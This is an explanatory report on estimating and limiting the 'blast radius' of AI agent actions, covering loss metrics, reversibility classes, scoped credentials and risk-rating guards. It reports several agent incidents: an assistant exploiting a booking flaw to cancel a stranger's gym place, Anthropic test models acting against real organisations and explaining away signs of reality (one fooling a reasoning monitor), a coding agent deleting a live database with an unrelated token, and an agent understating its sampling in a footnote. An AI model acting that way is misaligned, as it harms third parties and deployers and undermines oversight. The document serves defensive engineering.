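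The breadth of a permission is also a poor guide to how much damage an action can do. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes an agent that removes fraudulent emails from employees' mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox as long as it has no way to pass on what it reads, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message.

### Average, percentile or worst case

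The same mistake can cause losses of different sizes, so the blast radius is a range, and a company has to choose one figure to represent it. Suppose that out of a thousand faulty releases, the shop would catch 995 after an hour, at a cost of $400 each, and the other five after 100 hours over a long holiday, at a cost of $40,000 each. The average loss is about $600, the 99th percentile (the amount that at least 99% of cases do not exceed) is $400, and the worst case is $40,000.

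The average spreads a rare disaster over many cases in which little went wrong. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb an occasional disaster, but not for one that a single disaster would bankrupt. A percentile does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it. Here the 99th percentile would still be $400 even if a failure over the holiday cost $40 million. The worst case does not account for probability, and for many actions it has no clear limit. Almost any release could in principle contain a fault that ruins the shop, so a rule based on the worst case might treat all releases alike.

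Nagaraj and Lee prefer the average of the worst 1% of cases, which is about $20,000 for the shop. In their simulation, the 99th percentile was about $17,000, but the average of the worst 1% was about $166,000 because a few sessions ended in large transfers that nobody could recover. They limit both this average and, separately, the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. This seems the best option, but it requires knowledge of rare failures, which most companies have had little chance to learn about.

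All these figures also require different harms to be measured in a common unit. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars or breaches of regulation, and that using a fixed conversion rate hides a value judgement. A company can instead set a limit for each kind of harm and treat an action as high-consequence if it could exceed any of these limits.

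### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Undoing an action restores the system that the agent changed, but undoing its consequences is often impossible because they include what other people learned, did or lost.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A deleted customer record can meet all three if the agent can restore it from a backup before anyone needs it. An email fails the third condition once an outsider has received it. Cancelling a signed contract usually requires the other party's consent or a penalty. After a leak, a business can replace a password so that the old one stops working, but it can't replace a customer's medical history.

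Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes:

- **R0:** the call changes nothing outside the agent.
- **R1:** the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
- **R2:** a known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost.
- **R3:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort.
- **R4:** nobody can recall the effect or make up for it.

One classification puts the delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Each view fits some emails. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a password. A fixed class for the email tool will therefore sometimes be wrong.

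The class can depend on small details of the system. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs and reopened them, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

Undoing an action can also do damage. In another test, an agent edited a file, a second writer then edited it, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's work every time. A more careful method tried to remove only the agent's edit. It preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. At the shop, restoring last night's order database would erase every order placed since then, and the shop should count that loss when judging how reversible an action is.

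Few systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate programs through the screen, includes an undo window that marks the effects it can't reverse, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a full one.

Uploading code shows why reversibility alone is not enough to judge the damage an action can do. Programmers use the same command to "push" changes to a shared store, called a repository, whether it is private or public. If the code accidentally contains a password, a push to a private repository exposes it to a few colleagues, and the team can replace the password and remove the file. If the repository is public, a stranger may copy the password and use it before anyone notices. A spelling correction pushed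 to a public manual can't be recalled either, but it harms nobody. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy never lets an agent take an R4 action alone, so it would hold up the spelling correction too. They accept that reversibility does not replace a judgement of severity.

If the shop later publishes the private repository, an old password in its history becomes public too. That exposure belongs to the blast radius of the decision to publish, because publishing is the action that gives more people access to the password.

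### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australian media reported that a man's AI assistant had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. The man first asked for a place in a sold-out class, and the agent found a flaw that let it book classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation and used this to remove someone. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that he moved up one place.

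The AI Incident Database entry *Andrew Bird* dates the event to 30 April and describes the removal as a test of whether the cancellation would work. When Bird asked the agent to reverse the removal, it reported that it could not restore the other customer's place.

The loss was small and fell on one person, but it shows that reversibility depends on who is trying to undo the action and when. The system let the agent cancel but gave it no way to put the customer back. If the gym's staff could have reversed the cancellation, the action was in R3, since recovery needed a person. Once the class had taken place, nobody could give the customer that chance again.

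The agent could also do more than anyone had intended. A fault in the booking software allowed a gym member to cancel other people's reservations, which would not have appeared on a list of what members may do. This still counts toward the blast radius, because an agent can take any action the system will accept. Someone who deploys an agent on another party's system therefore can't fully know its blast radius.

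### Many small actions

A company that assesses each call separately will miss the total damage from repeated calls. One cancellation removes one customer, but an agent could repeat it for everyone on the list. If the shop lets its agent grant refunds of up to $10 without asking, each mistake is trivial, but a thousand of them could cost $10,000.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a cumulative budget for agents that delegate work to each other. Each resource gets a weight between 0 and 1, and every action uses up some of the budget before it runs. The agent can reach only resources whose weight is no more than the remaining budget. With a budget of 1, an agent that has used 0.9 can no longer reach a resource with a weight of 0.2.

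A budget of this kind works if the harms add up, but they don't always. Suppose the shop has ten backup copies of its old orders and no other record, and the agent deletes copies to save space. The first nine deletions do no immediate harm, but the tenth destroys the last copy. *Bounded Agents* assigns the weights when a company deploys the system, so all ten deletions would count equally. If the blast radius instead depends on the current state of the system, the last deletion has by far the largest.

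The chance of a mistake also grows with each step. Nagaraj and Lee give the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the probability of harm at each step and T is the number of steps. If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in a thousand steps is 63%.

### Permitted steps that do harm together

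Different actions can also combine to do harm that none could do alone. The shop's agent may read customers' addresses to print labels, and it may email suppliers. If it emails the addresses to a supplier, it has leaked them through two permitted actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that even with approval gates, damage can come from actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

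The definition can handle this if the state of the system includes what the agent has already read. An email to a supplier then has a small blast radius at the start of a session and a large one after the agent has opened the customer list. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list.

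The researchers applied the rule to recordings of agents at work, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. It would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simpler rule. The eleven additional attacks were all flagged because the rule treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put secret text into the web address it requests. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the rule required approval in only 18 of the attacks.

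A reviewer who looks for the worst single step can easily overlook a chain of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending a file to an attacker and then deleting the original. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades attacks on agents from L0 to L6 and reserves L6 for these chains. Three AI models that graded recordings on this scale mostly agreed with a rule-based program, but they graded every chain as if it were a single external message.

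*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a blast radius for pairs of actions, based on how sensitive the resources involved are and where they sit in the company's structure. Copying a database and then deleting it scores zero, because both actions involve the same resource. The score can't be used to estimate the loss, because it measures only how widely two actions span an organisation, while other rules cover the severity of the operations.

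### Whose loss counts

At the gym, another customer lost a place and the man who deployed the agent gained one. If he had counted only his own losses, he would have put the blast radius at zero. The AI Incident Database lists him as the deployer and includes the removed customer among those harmed.

Companies have the same incentive to overlook other people's losses. Nagaraj and Lee's framework lets the deployer define which kinds of harm to measure. But in their model of attacks that spread between firms, each firm spends too little on prevention because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. The shortfall grows with the harm the firm can pass on. A measure meant to limit damage should therefore include everyone's losses, even those the deployer would not have to pay for.

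Owiredu-Ashley's scale ranks any effect on another party above irreversible harm to the user alone. This gives outsiders some weight, but it does not account for the size of the harm, so an unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider could rank above the destruction of the user's only copy of their files.

Deployers can usually tell when an action involves strangers, even though they often can't tell how much those strangers stand to lose. After the gym incident, Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), recommended human review, particularly where an agent may deal with third-party services or other users. Review helps only if the reviewer is willing to refuse an action that would benefit them. The organisation that receives an agent's requests can also set limits. The gym's software could have prevented the removal by accepting a cancellation only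 from the customer who held the reservation.

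## How blast radius is estimated before an action runs

Suppose the online shop gives an agent the job of refunding customers. The agent may pay back up to $50 at a time and make up to 200 refunds an hour, and the shop expects to notice and stop a run of wrong refunds within three hours. The most it can lose is:

$50 × 200 × 3 = $30,000

This is a ceiling, because it assumes that every refund is wrong and for the full amount. The shop can lower it by changing any of the limits:

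| Change | Calculation | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 × 200 × 3 | $30,000 |
| $25 a refund | $25 × 200 × 3 | $15,000 |
| 50 refunds an hour | $50 × 50 × 3 | $7,500 |
| Staff notice after 15 minutes | $50 × 200 × 0.25 | $2,500 |
| Staff notice after a 14-hour night | $50 × 200 × 14 | $140,000 |
| A total budget of $5,000 a day | The budget stops the refunds | $5,000 a day |

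Halving any of the three numbers halves the loss. Payment software can enforce the first two, but the three hours are a guess about how closely people watch, and that guess is much too short if the fault starts at night. A daily budget limits each day's loss even if nobody is watching.

Now suppose the agent's credential was copied from a manager's and still allows it to change prices. The agent enters $3 for a coffee machine that costs $300. If 100 people an hour buy one, the shop undercharges them by $89,100 in three hours. The shop may be able to cancel some of the orders, but word of the bargain could also bring in many more buyers. The $30,000 estimate was correct for refunds but left out the agent's ability to change prices.

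### Listing what a credential can reach

To avoid that mistake, an engineer can start from the credential and list everything it gives access to. On a cloud service such as AWS, this means finding the identity behind the credential and collecting the policies attached to it. Many policies use wildcards, which the engineer has to expand into individual actions. A single wildcard for AWS's storage service covers 106 actions, according to *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026). The engineer then adds the permissions that resources themselves grant, and repeats the process for every other role the identity can take on. The result is a graph of permissions. *SoK* describes methods that define an agent's potential impact as every resource it can reach in such a graph.

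These lists are often far longer than necessary. Yeboah-Duako and Datta used the source code of 789 open-source applications that run on AWS to work out which permissions each one used, then compared them with the permissions its developers had granted. On average, an application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. Wildcards pushed up the average, and about half the applications had no excess permissions.

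The researchers could tell from the code which permissions were necessary because an ordinary program makes only the calls its programmers wrote. An agent chooses its calls as it works, so it may mistakenly use a permission it doesn't need, even if nobody attacks it.

A correct list can also go out of date without the shop changing anything, because cloud providers sometimes revise the ready-made policies they supply. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how, in December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy that was supposed to reveal only information about them. Some access appears in no policy because it comes from a flaw, like the one that let a gym member cancel a stranger's place.

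Compiling the list is tedious, so a company might ask an agent to do it. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read-only access to a company's live AWS accounts and asked them 28 questions, such as which identities would give an attacker the widest reach. They put the same questions to a security product that maps the accounts in advance, then pooled everything the three systems found. On the four questions about blast radius, each coding agent found under 30% of the pool, weighted by importance, and the security product found 60%. Goldberg and colleagues work for the company that makes the product, so the comparison needs some caution. Even 60% may be too high, because the pool leaves out anything all three systems missed.

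One of the errors shows that such a list can omit permissions, which a reader can't discover by checking the ones it includes. When the researchers asked which roles could read the company's stored files, Claude Code answered that none of the storage containers had a policy of its own. It had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 containers and mentioned this only in a note below the answer. In fact, 65 containers had policies that granted read access to anyone, although other settings may have blocked some of that access.

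### Tracing what depends on the target

A list of permissions covers only the resources an agent can change directly. If a wholesale partner's website copies the shop's prices, a wrong price will spread to that site, even though the agent can't access it. Engineers trace such effects with a dependency graph, which shows what each service relies on.

The system tested in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, called GuardedAct, does this for a language model that repairs failing web services. The model can propose five types of repair, including restarting a service and undoing a configuration change. GuardedAct estimates the blast radius of each proposal in four steps:

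1. It finds every service within three links of the target. In a pilot study, services further away suffered less than 2% of the total degradation.
2. It applies the repair to a simplified copy of the system and replays five minutes of recent measurements.
3. It counts a service as degraded while its error rate is more than five percentage points above normal, or its slowest responses take over 50% longer.
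4. It adds up the proportion of time each service spends degraded, giving busier services more weight.

GuardedAct then combines this score with a rating of how easily that type of repair can be undone, from 0.9 for undoing a configuration change to 0.1 for a restart:

confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the proposals) × (1 − reversibility)

A repair that scores at least 0.6 runs automatically, and the others go to a person.

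The researchers ran 500 trials on a test version of a social network. When the model's repairs ran without checks, they degraded 25.6% of the services that had been working. With GuardedAct the figure was 5.2%. Part of the improvement came from restricting the model to five types of repair, which alone reduced the figure to 14.2% without any simulation. GuardedAct also sent 35% of the repairs to people, so its result depends partly on their work.

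The formula is flawed because it compares each repair with the proposed repair that has the largest blast radius. If a restart with a blast radius of 4 is the only proposal, its confidence is 0.1 and a person reviews it. If the model also proposes a repair with a blast radius of 10, the restart's confidence rises to 0.64 and the restart runs automatically, though it is no safer. Dividing each blast radius by a fixed maximum would avoid this.

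The researchers acknowledge that GuardedAct also assumes a complete dependency graph. The graph is wrong if two systems that people believe to be separate share a dependency. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an incident in which a single identity could reach both a live database and its backup. People treat a backup as separate because it has a different purpose, but software that checks only whether an identity has access ignores that purpose. A company that had classified deleting the database as reversible because it had backups would have underestimated the loss by the database's full value.

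Agents can also affect each other through shared resources. The refund agent might rely on order notes that a customer-service agent writes, so a false note could lead to a wrong refund. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* maps these influences from the agents' permissions, including the messages they can send each other. The map shows which combinations deserve review, but it can't show whether one agent has misled another. IMDA recommends a similar method called taint tracing, which follows untrusted data, such as a customer's email, through every workflow it could enter.

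### Previewing the change

Software can sometimes work out what a change would do without making it. Many companies describe their servers and databases in text files and use a tool such as Terraform to make the real systems match. Before changing anything, the tool can print a plan of what it would create, alter or destroy. If an agent meant to change one setting but the plan shows that this would replace the whole database, a reviewer can stop the change.

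A plan is only as accurate as the tool's knowledge of the real systems, which tend to drift from their written descriptions. *RIVA* (2026), which presents a way to detect this drift, attributes it to manual repairs, automatic scaling and faults that misconfigure a resource without reporting an error. If someone connected a reporting program to the database by hand during an emergency, a plan to delete the database might not mention that program. A plan also lists the affected resources without showing what would be lost, so deleting a database takes up one line whether it contains test data or every order the shop has received.

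For a purchase, the preview is usually a quote. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, and the flight is non-refundable. The agent could have avoided this by getting both quotes first and adding them up. But a quote can't predict how other people will react. In a negotiation, the only way to learn the other side's response is to make the offer, and a supplier who receives it may start work that the agent can't undo by withdrawing the offer.

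Commands on a computer allow a more realistic preview. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system called Caper that saves a snapshot of a sandbox and runs the command there. Caper summarizes the command's effects on files and the network in a short report, which a language model compares with the task. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, by contrast, judges a command without observing its effects. Restoring a snapshot can't recall messages that have already been sent. A sandbox can block outgoing messages, but then the preview won't show what the recipient would have done.

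A trial run also covers only one starting state. To find out which tools change anything, *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) runs each tool in a simulator from up to 40 different states and compares the simulator before and after each call. It treats the results as evidence rather than proof, because a tool might behave differently in an untested state. Waghmare and Sufi found such a case in Git, a program that records versions of code. Their draft list classed saving a new version as fully reversible, but the documented way to undo it did not restore everything if Git was in the middle of merging two versions.

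### Scoring sheets

Previews and simulations take effort for every action. With a scoring sheet, someone answers questions about a tool or task beforehand, and the answers determine how much freedom the agent gets.

The simplest way to estimate blast radius is to label each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets the supplier mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) also label the resources that each tool reads and changes. They judge a tool by its consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive.

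Labels are quick to check, but useful ones are rare. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools offered through the official MCP registry. About three-quarters had at least one label, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and filled in every field on all of them. Many of the labels were also little help in judging risk. Only 12.9% of the tools were both able to make changes and labeled as destructive or non-destructive.

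Even careful reviewers can classify the same tool differently. Waghmare and Sufi created the R0–R4 reversibility classes, and one of them rated 148 tools with AI assistance. Those ratings matched the project's draft list for only 75 tools, and most of the others were stricter than the draft. Waghmare and Sufi attribute some of the disagreement to different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. They also translated MCP labels into their classes and compared the results with the draft list for 481 tools. For 61, the two methods gave different answers about whether the agent needed approval.

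IMDA's framework has a broader scoring sheet for deciding whether an agent suits a particular use. Singapore's government launched the framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry. Version 1.5, published in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood and lists factors for each:

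| Factor | Counts towards | What increases the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Impact | Errors are less tolerable, or important business processes depend on the agent |
| Sensitive data | Impact | The agent can read it, especially if it remembers it between sessions |
| Scope of actions | Impact | The agent can make changes as well as read, or has many possible actions |
| Reversibility | Impact | Changes are hard to undo or create obligations, such as a contract |
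| External systems | Both | The agent could leak data to them or disrupt them, and attackers could use them to reach it |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent uses its own judgement instead of following a set procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | The task has many steps or needs difficult analysis |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The organisation has less visibility and control |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents interact or make decisions together |

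IMDA counts autonomy under likelihood because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable and so more likely to make mistakes. For example, if the shop replaces the refund agent's step-by-step instructions with a request to use good judgement, wrong refunds become more likely, but each can still cost no more than $50.

Autonomy can also affect impact by changing how long a mistake lasts. If the shop stops supervising the agent and notices errors after six hours instead of three, the possible loss doubles to $60,000. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for people to stop them before they do harm. It already counts access to external systems under both headings, and could reasonably do the same for autonomy when less supervision means people notice errors later.

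The framework is better at making people consider a risk than at measuring it. It doesn't weight the factors, so two organisations could answer every question the same way and still reach different decisions.

### The Dayos help desk

IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a business software company in Singapore that replaced its IT help desk software with an agent. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

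Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to divide the requests into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 60% of requests, low severity and fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | It proposes a solution, the user confirms or objects, and it adjusts until the request is closed. No engineer takes part. |
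| 2: 30%, moderate severity and partly reversible | Updates to the list of accounts used in bookkeeping, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | It investigates and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve. |
| 3: 10%, high severity and limited reversibility | Live deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. People handle these requests. |

For every tier 1 action, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Dayos plans to reconsider some tier 3 actions once safeguards improve.

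The third question is a sensible addition because approval offers little protection if the reviewer can't follow what the agent is doing. A severe action that a person can review properly might fit tier 2. Dayos also chose not to automate the most dangerous requests, which is easier to enforce than a promise to review them carefully.

Some of Dayos's categories seem doubtful, though. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, it can reset it again, but it can't undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime. The user's confirmation doesn't help, because the impostor is the one confirming. Granting an access request changes someone's permissions in practice, yet Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 and permission changes in tier 3. The audit might catch such a mistake, but only afterward, and only if it falls in the sample.

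The percentages are shares of requests, so they don't show how much of the risk is in each tier. The 10% in tier 3 could easily account for most of the possible damage. IMDA gives no error rates for the agent, so the case is better evidence that a company can run such a system than that its tiers are right.

### Models that rate the next action

A fixed sheet can't anticipate every situation, so some researchers have a model judge each action as it comes up. The main difficulty is that most actions are harmless, so a model can miss the harmful ones and still be right most of the time.

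*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a test of probes, small programs that try to predict something from a language model's internal activity. One probe predicted whether the model's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it classified 90.3% of 987 calls correctly. But 876 of those calls were low-risk, so a program that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. Of the 69 high-risk calls, the probe rated three as medium and 17 as low, so a company that used it to decide which calls needed approval would have let almost a quarter of the high-risk calls through as low-risk.

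Other systems use a world model, which predicts the result of an agent's action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven models on recordings of agents doing simulated office work and household tasks. The models often had good overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. Several were also much worse at detecting risks more than one action ahead, a serious weakness because a harmless step can prepare for a harmful one.

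The researchers then used predictions to guide four agents. When a guard checked actions beforehand and sent risky ones back for revision, all four agents followed the limits on tools and data more closely in the office tasks. Their scores rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100. The guard also used about six times as much text processing. On the household tasks, confirmed safe completions increased for one agent and decreased for the other three.

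It is unclear whether the predictions themselves caused the improvement. In one test, Zhao and colleagues reversed them, so that the guard treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. The agent's safety score rose to 90, higher than with the correct predictions, while its task completion score fell from 82 to 14. An agent that gets very little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a high safety score doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement.

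In another test, the guard ran each action in a copy of the environment and used the actual result instead of a prediction. The safety score was about the same as with predictions, and the agent still broke rules later in the task. Knowing the immediate effect of one action wasn't enough, because the harm also depended on what the agent did next.

Predictions can even give an agent false confidence. When Zhao and colleagues let agents choose whether to consult the predictor, one agent preparing to publish something received a forecast of zero risk, took it as confirmation, and went ahead without any further check.

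### Rare large losses

An estimate based on past actions can easily omit the worst outcome because it hasn't happened yet. GuardedAct, for example, set the boundaries between its low, medium and high risk labels using 50 past incidents. If one incident in a hundred is a disaster, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of 50 contains none.

Even a longer record can leave a large risk undetected. Suppose the shop's agent has changed 1,000 prices without a serious mistake. The true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 1 in 330, since an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 changes safely. If each serious mistake costs $100,000, losses at that rate would average about $300 per change, even though the shop has recorded none so far.

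Even this calculation assumes that future changes resemble past ones. The record might cover only ordinary weekdays, and the next change might come during a sale or involve a new type of product. For rare losses, a limit that software enforces, such as a maximum price change of 20%, is more dependable than an estimate from experience, because the shop needs to know only that the limit works and doesn't have to estimate how often the agent would have exceeded it.

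### Wrong beliefs about isolation

If a company wrongly believes an agent can't affect anything real, it will estimate the blast radius as close to zero. Anthropic made this mistake with its own models in a series of cybersecurity tests.

In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident.

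The details of the mistaken beliefs varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The company had no connection to the test, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of its live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in what it described as a simulated software library. The library was the public one for the Python programming language, and 15 real systems ran the package in about an hour.
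- An internal research model concluded that it was working in a replica of the internet. It was on the real one, and it stopped its attack when it realised this.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the misconfiguration and to the false beliefs it had given the models. In September, it revised this view because the models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real and had tended to explain it away. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer evidence, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic nevertheless believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

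The belief that the tests were isolated made every part of the estimate too low. The tests seemed able to reach only fictional machines. It also seemed acceptable to run the models without the safeguards that released versions have, which made harmful actions more likely. Nobody watched closely enough to notice the incidents quickly. Anthropic found the first three in July, though the earliest had taken place in April. Its first search missed a fourth, from January, which came to light in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach in July had not noticed anything themselves.

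Asking another model to rate the actions might not have helped. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. These would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its surroundings can repeat the agent's mistakes.

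Testing the boundary directly is more reliable. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem. For ordinary deployments, IMDA similarly recommends attempting forbidden actions to make sure that the restrictions work. At the shop, someone could use the refund agent's credential to try to change the price of a test product. If the price changes, the $30,000 estimate is wrong, and the shop learns this before any customer buys a mispriced product.

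## Scoped credentials

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

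PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for everything else, including deleting storage. In nine seconds, a single API call deleted the volume that held the live customer data and its backups.

A scoped credential works only for named actions, resources, amounts or periods. If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, whatever the agent intended.

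### Three accounts of one deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that Railway had given no warning of how much the token could do and required no confirmation for the deletion. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased both, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

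*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, matches the other account on the deletion but differs on the backups and the token. The ordinary backups had only appeared to be gone, and Railway keeps extra ones at another site in case of disaster. It recovered all the data. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent's request went through an older route that deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

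Crane described every Railway token as all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower types existed and that PocketOS's token was of the widest type, though he conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API*, its documentation for developers, does list narrower tokens, one for a single workspace and another for a single environment of one project, such as staging. Crane therefore overstated the problem, but the documentation mentions no way to limit either token to particular operations. A narrower token for managing the live site's domains would still have had to cover the live environment, so it could presumably have deleted the live storage as well.

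The third account is the agent's. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which may not match what caused the action. The command and the token's scope are better established, because Railway confirms both.

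News reports give different dates for the deletion and the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April. Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which would be Friday 24 April, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday, and the same article places 23 April one day before the incident. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows the announcement dated 27 April, perhaps because of a time zone difference.

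The length of the outage is also uncertain. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, reports that it lasted 30 hours. But that figure is how long Crane had been waiting, when the post went up, for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again from the old backup, with three months of records missing. The company recovered those records about two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, so most of the delay came before the work began.

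### From scopes to detailed permissions

Many online services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program asks for one or more scopes, which are short labels such as "email" or "profile". If the user agrees, the service issues a token with those scopes.

A label works well for permission to read a profile but poorly for permission to make a particular payment. *RFC 9396*, an internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives the example of a transfer of 45 euros to a named merchant. A scope called "payments" would cover that transfer and every other one. The standard replaces the label with a structured request whose fields can specify the permitted actions, the service where the token works, the type of data and the individual resource. Designers of a payment service can add fields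 for the amount, the currency and the recipient's account.

These fields are easy to get wrong because each entry in a request covers every combination of its values. A program that lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data in one entry gets all four combinations. If it only needs to read contacts and write photos, it has to list those as two separate entries. The standard protects against some mistakes by requiring a service to refuse any request with a field it doesn't recognise. If a developer misspells the field for the maximum amount, the service returns an error instead of a token without a maximum.

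### Short lives and named actors

A token can also expire. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can exchange one token for another suited to the next step. In its example, a website receives a user's token and needs to call a second service to answer the request. The website exchanges the token for a new one that works only at the second service and expires after a minute.

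If a token expires quickly, a thief has less time to use it. Quick expiry would not have helped much at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, so a short-lived token still needs narrow permissions. Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one also leaves the original valid, so an agent that keeps both can still do everything the broad token allows.

The new token can record who is acting for whom. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, in which the receiving service can't tell the agent from the user, from delegation, in which the token identifies both. If the shop's refund agent impersonates a manager, the payment records will show only that the manager made the refund. With delegation, they will show that the agent made it on the manager's behalf, and the payment system can apply stricter limits to the agent than to the manager.

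### One token, field by field

The shop's refund agent had a credential copied from a manager's, which also allowed it to change prices. The shop could replace it with a token for a single refund:

| Limit | Manager's token | Refund token | Where the limit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Anything the manager may do | Issue a refund | The "actions" field |
| Service | All the shop's systems | The payment system | The "locations" field |
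| Resource | Every order | Order 4817 | The "identifier" field |
| Amount | None | $50 | A field the payment system defines |
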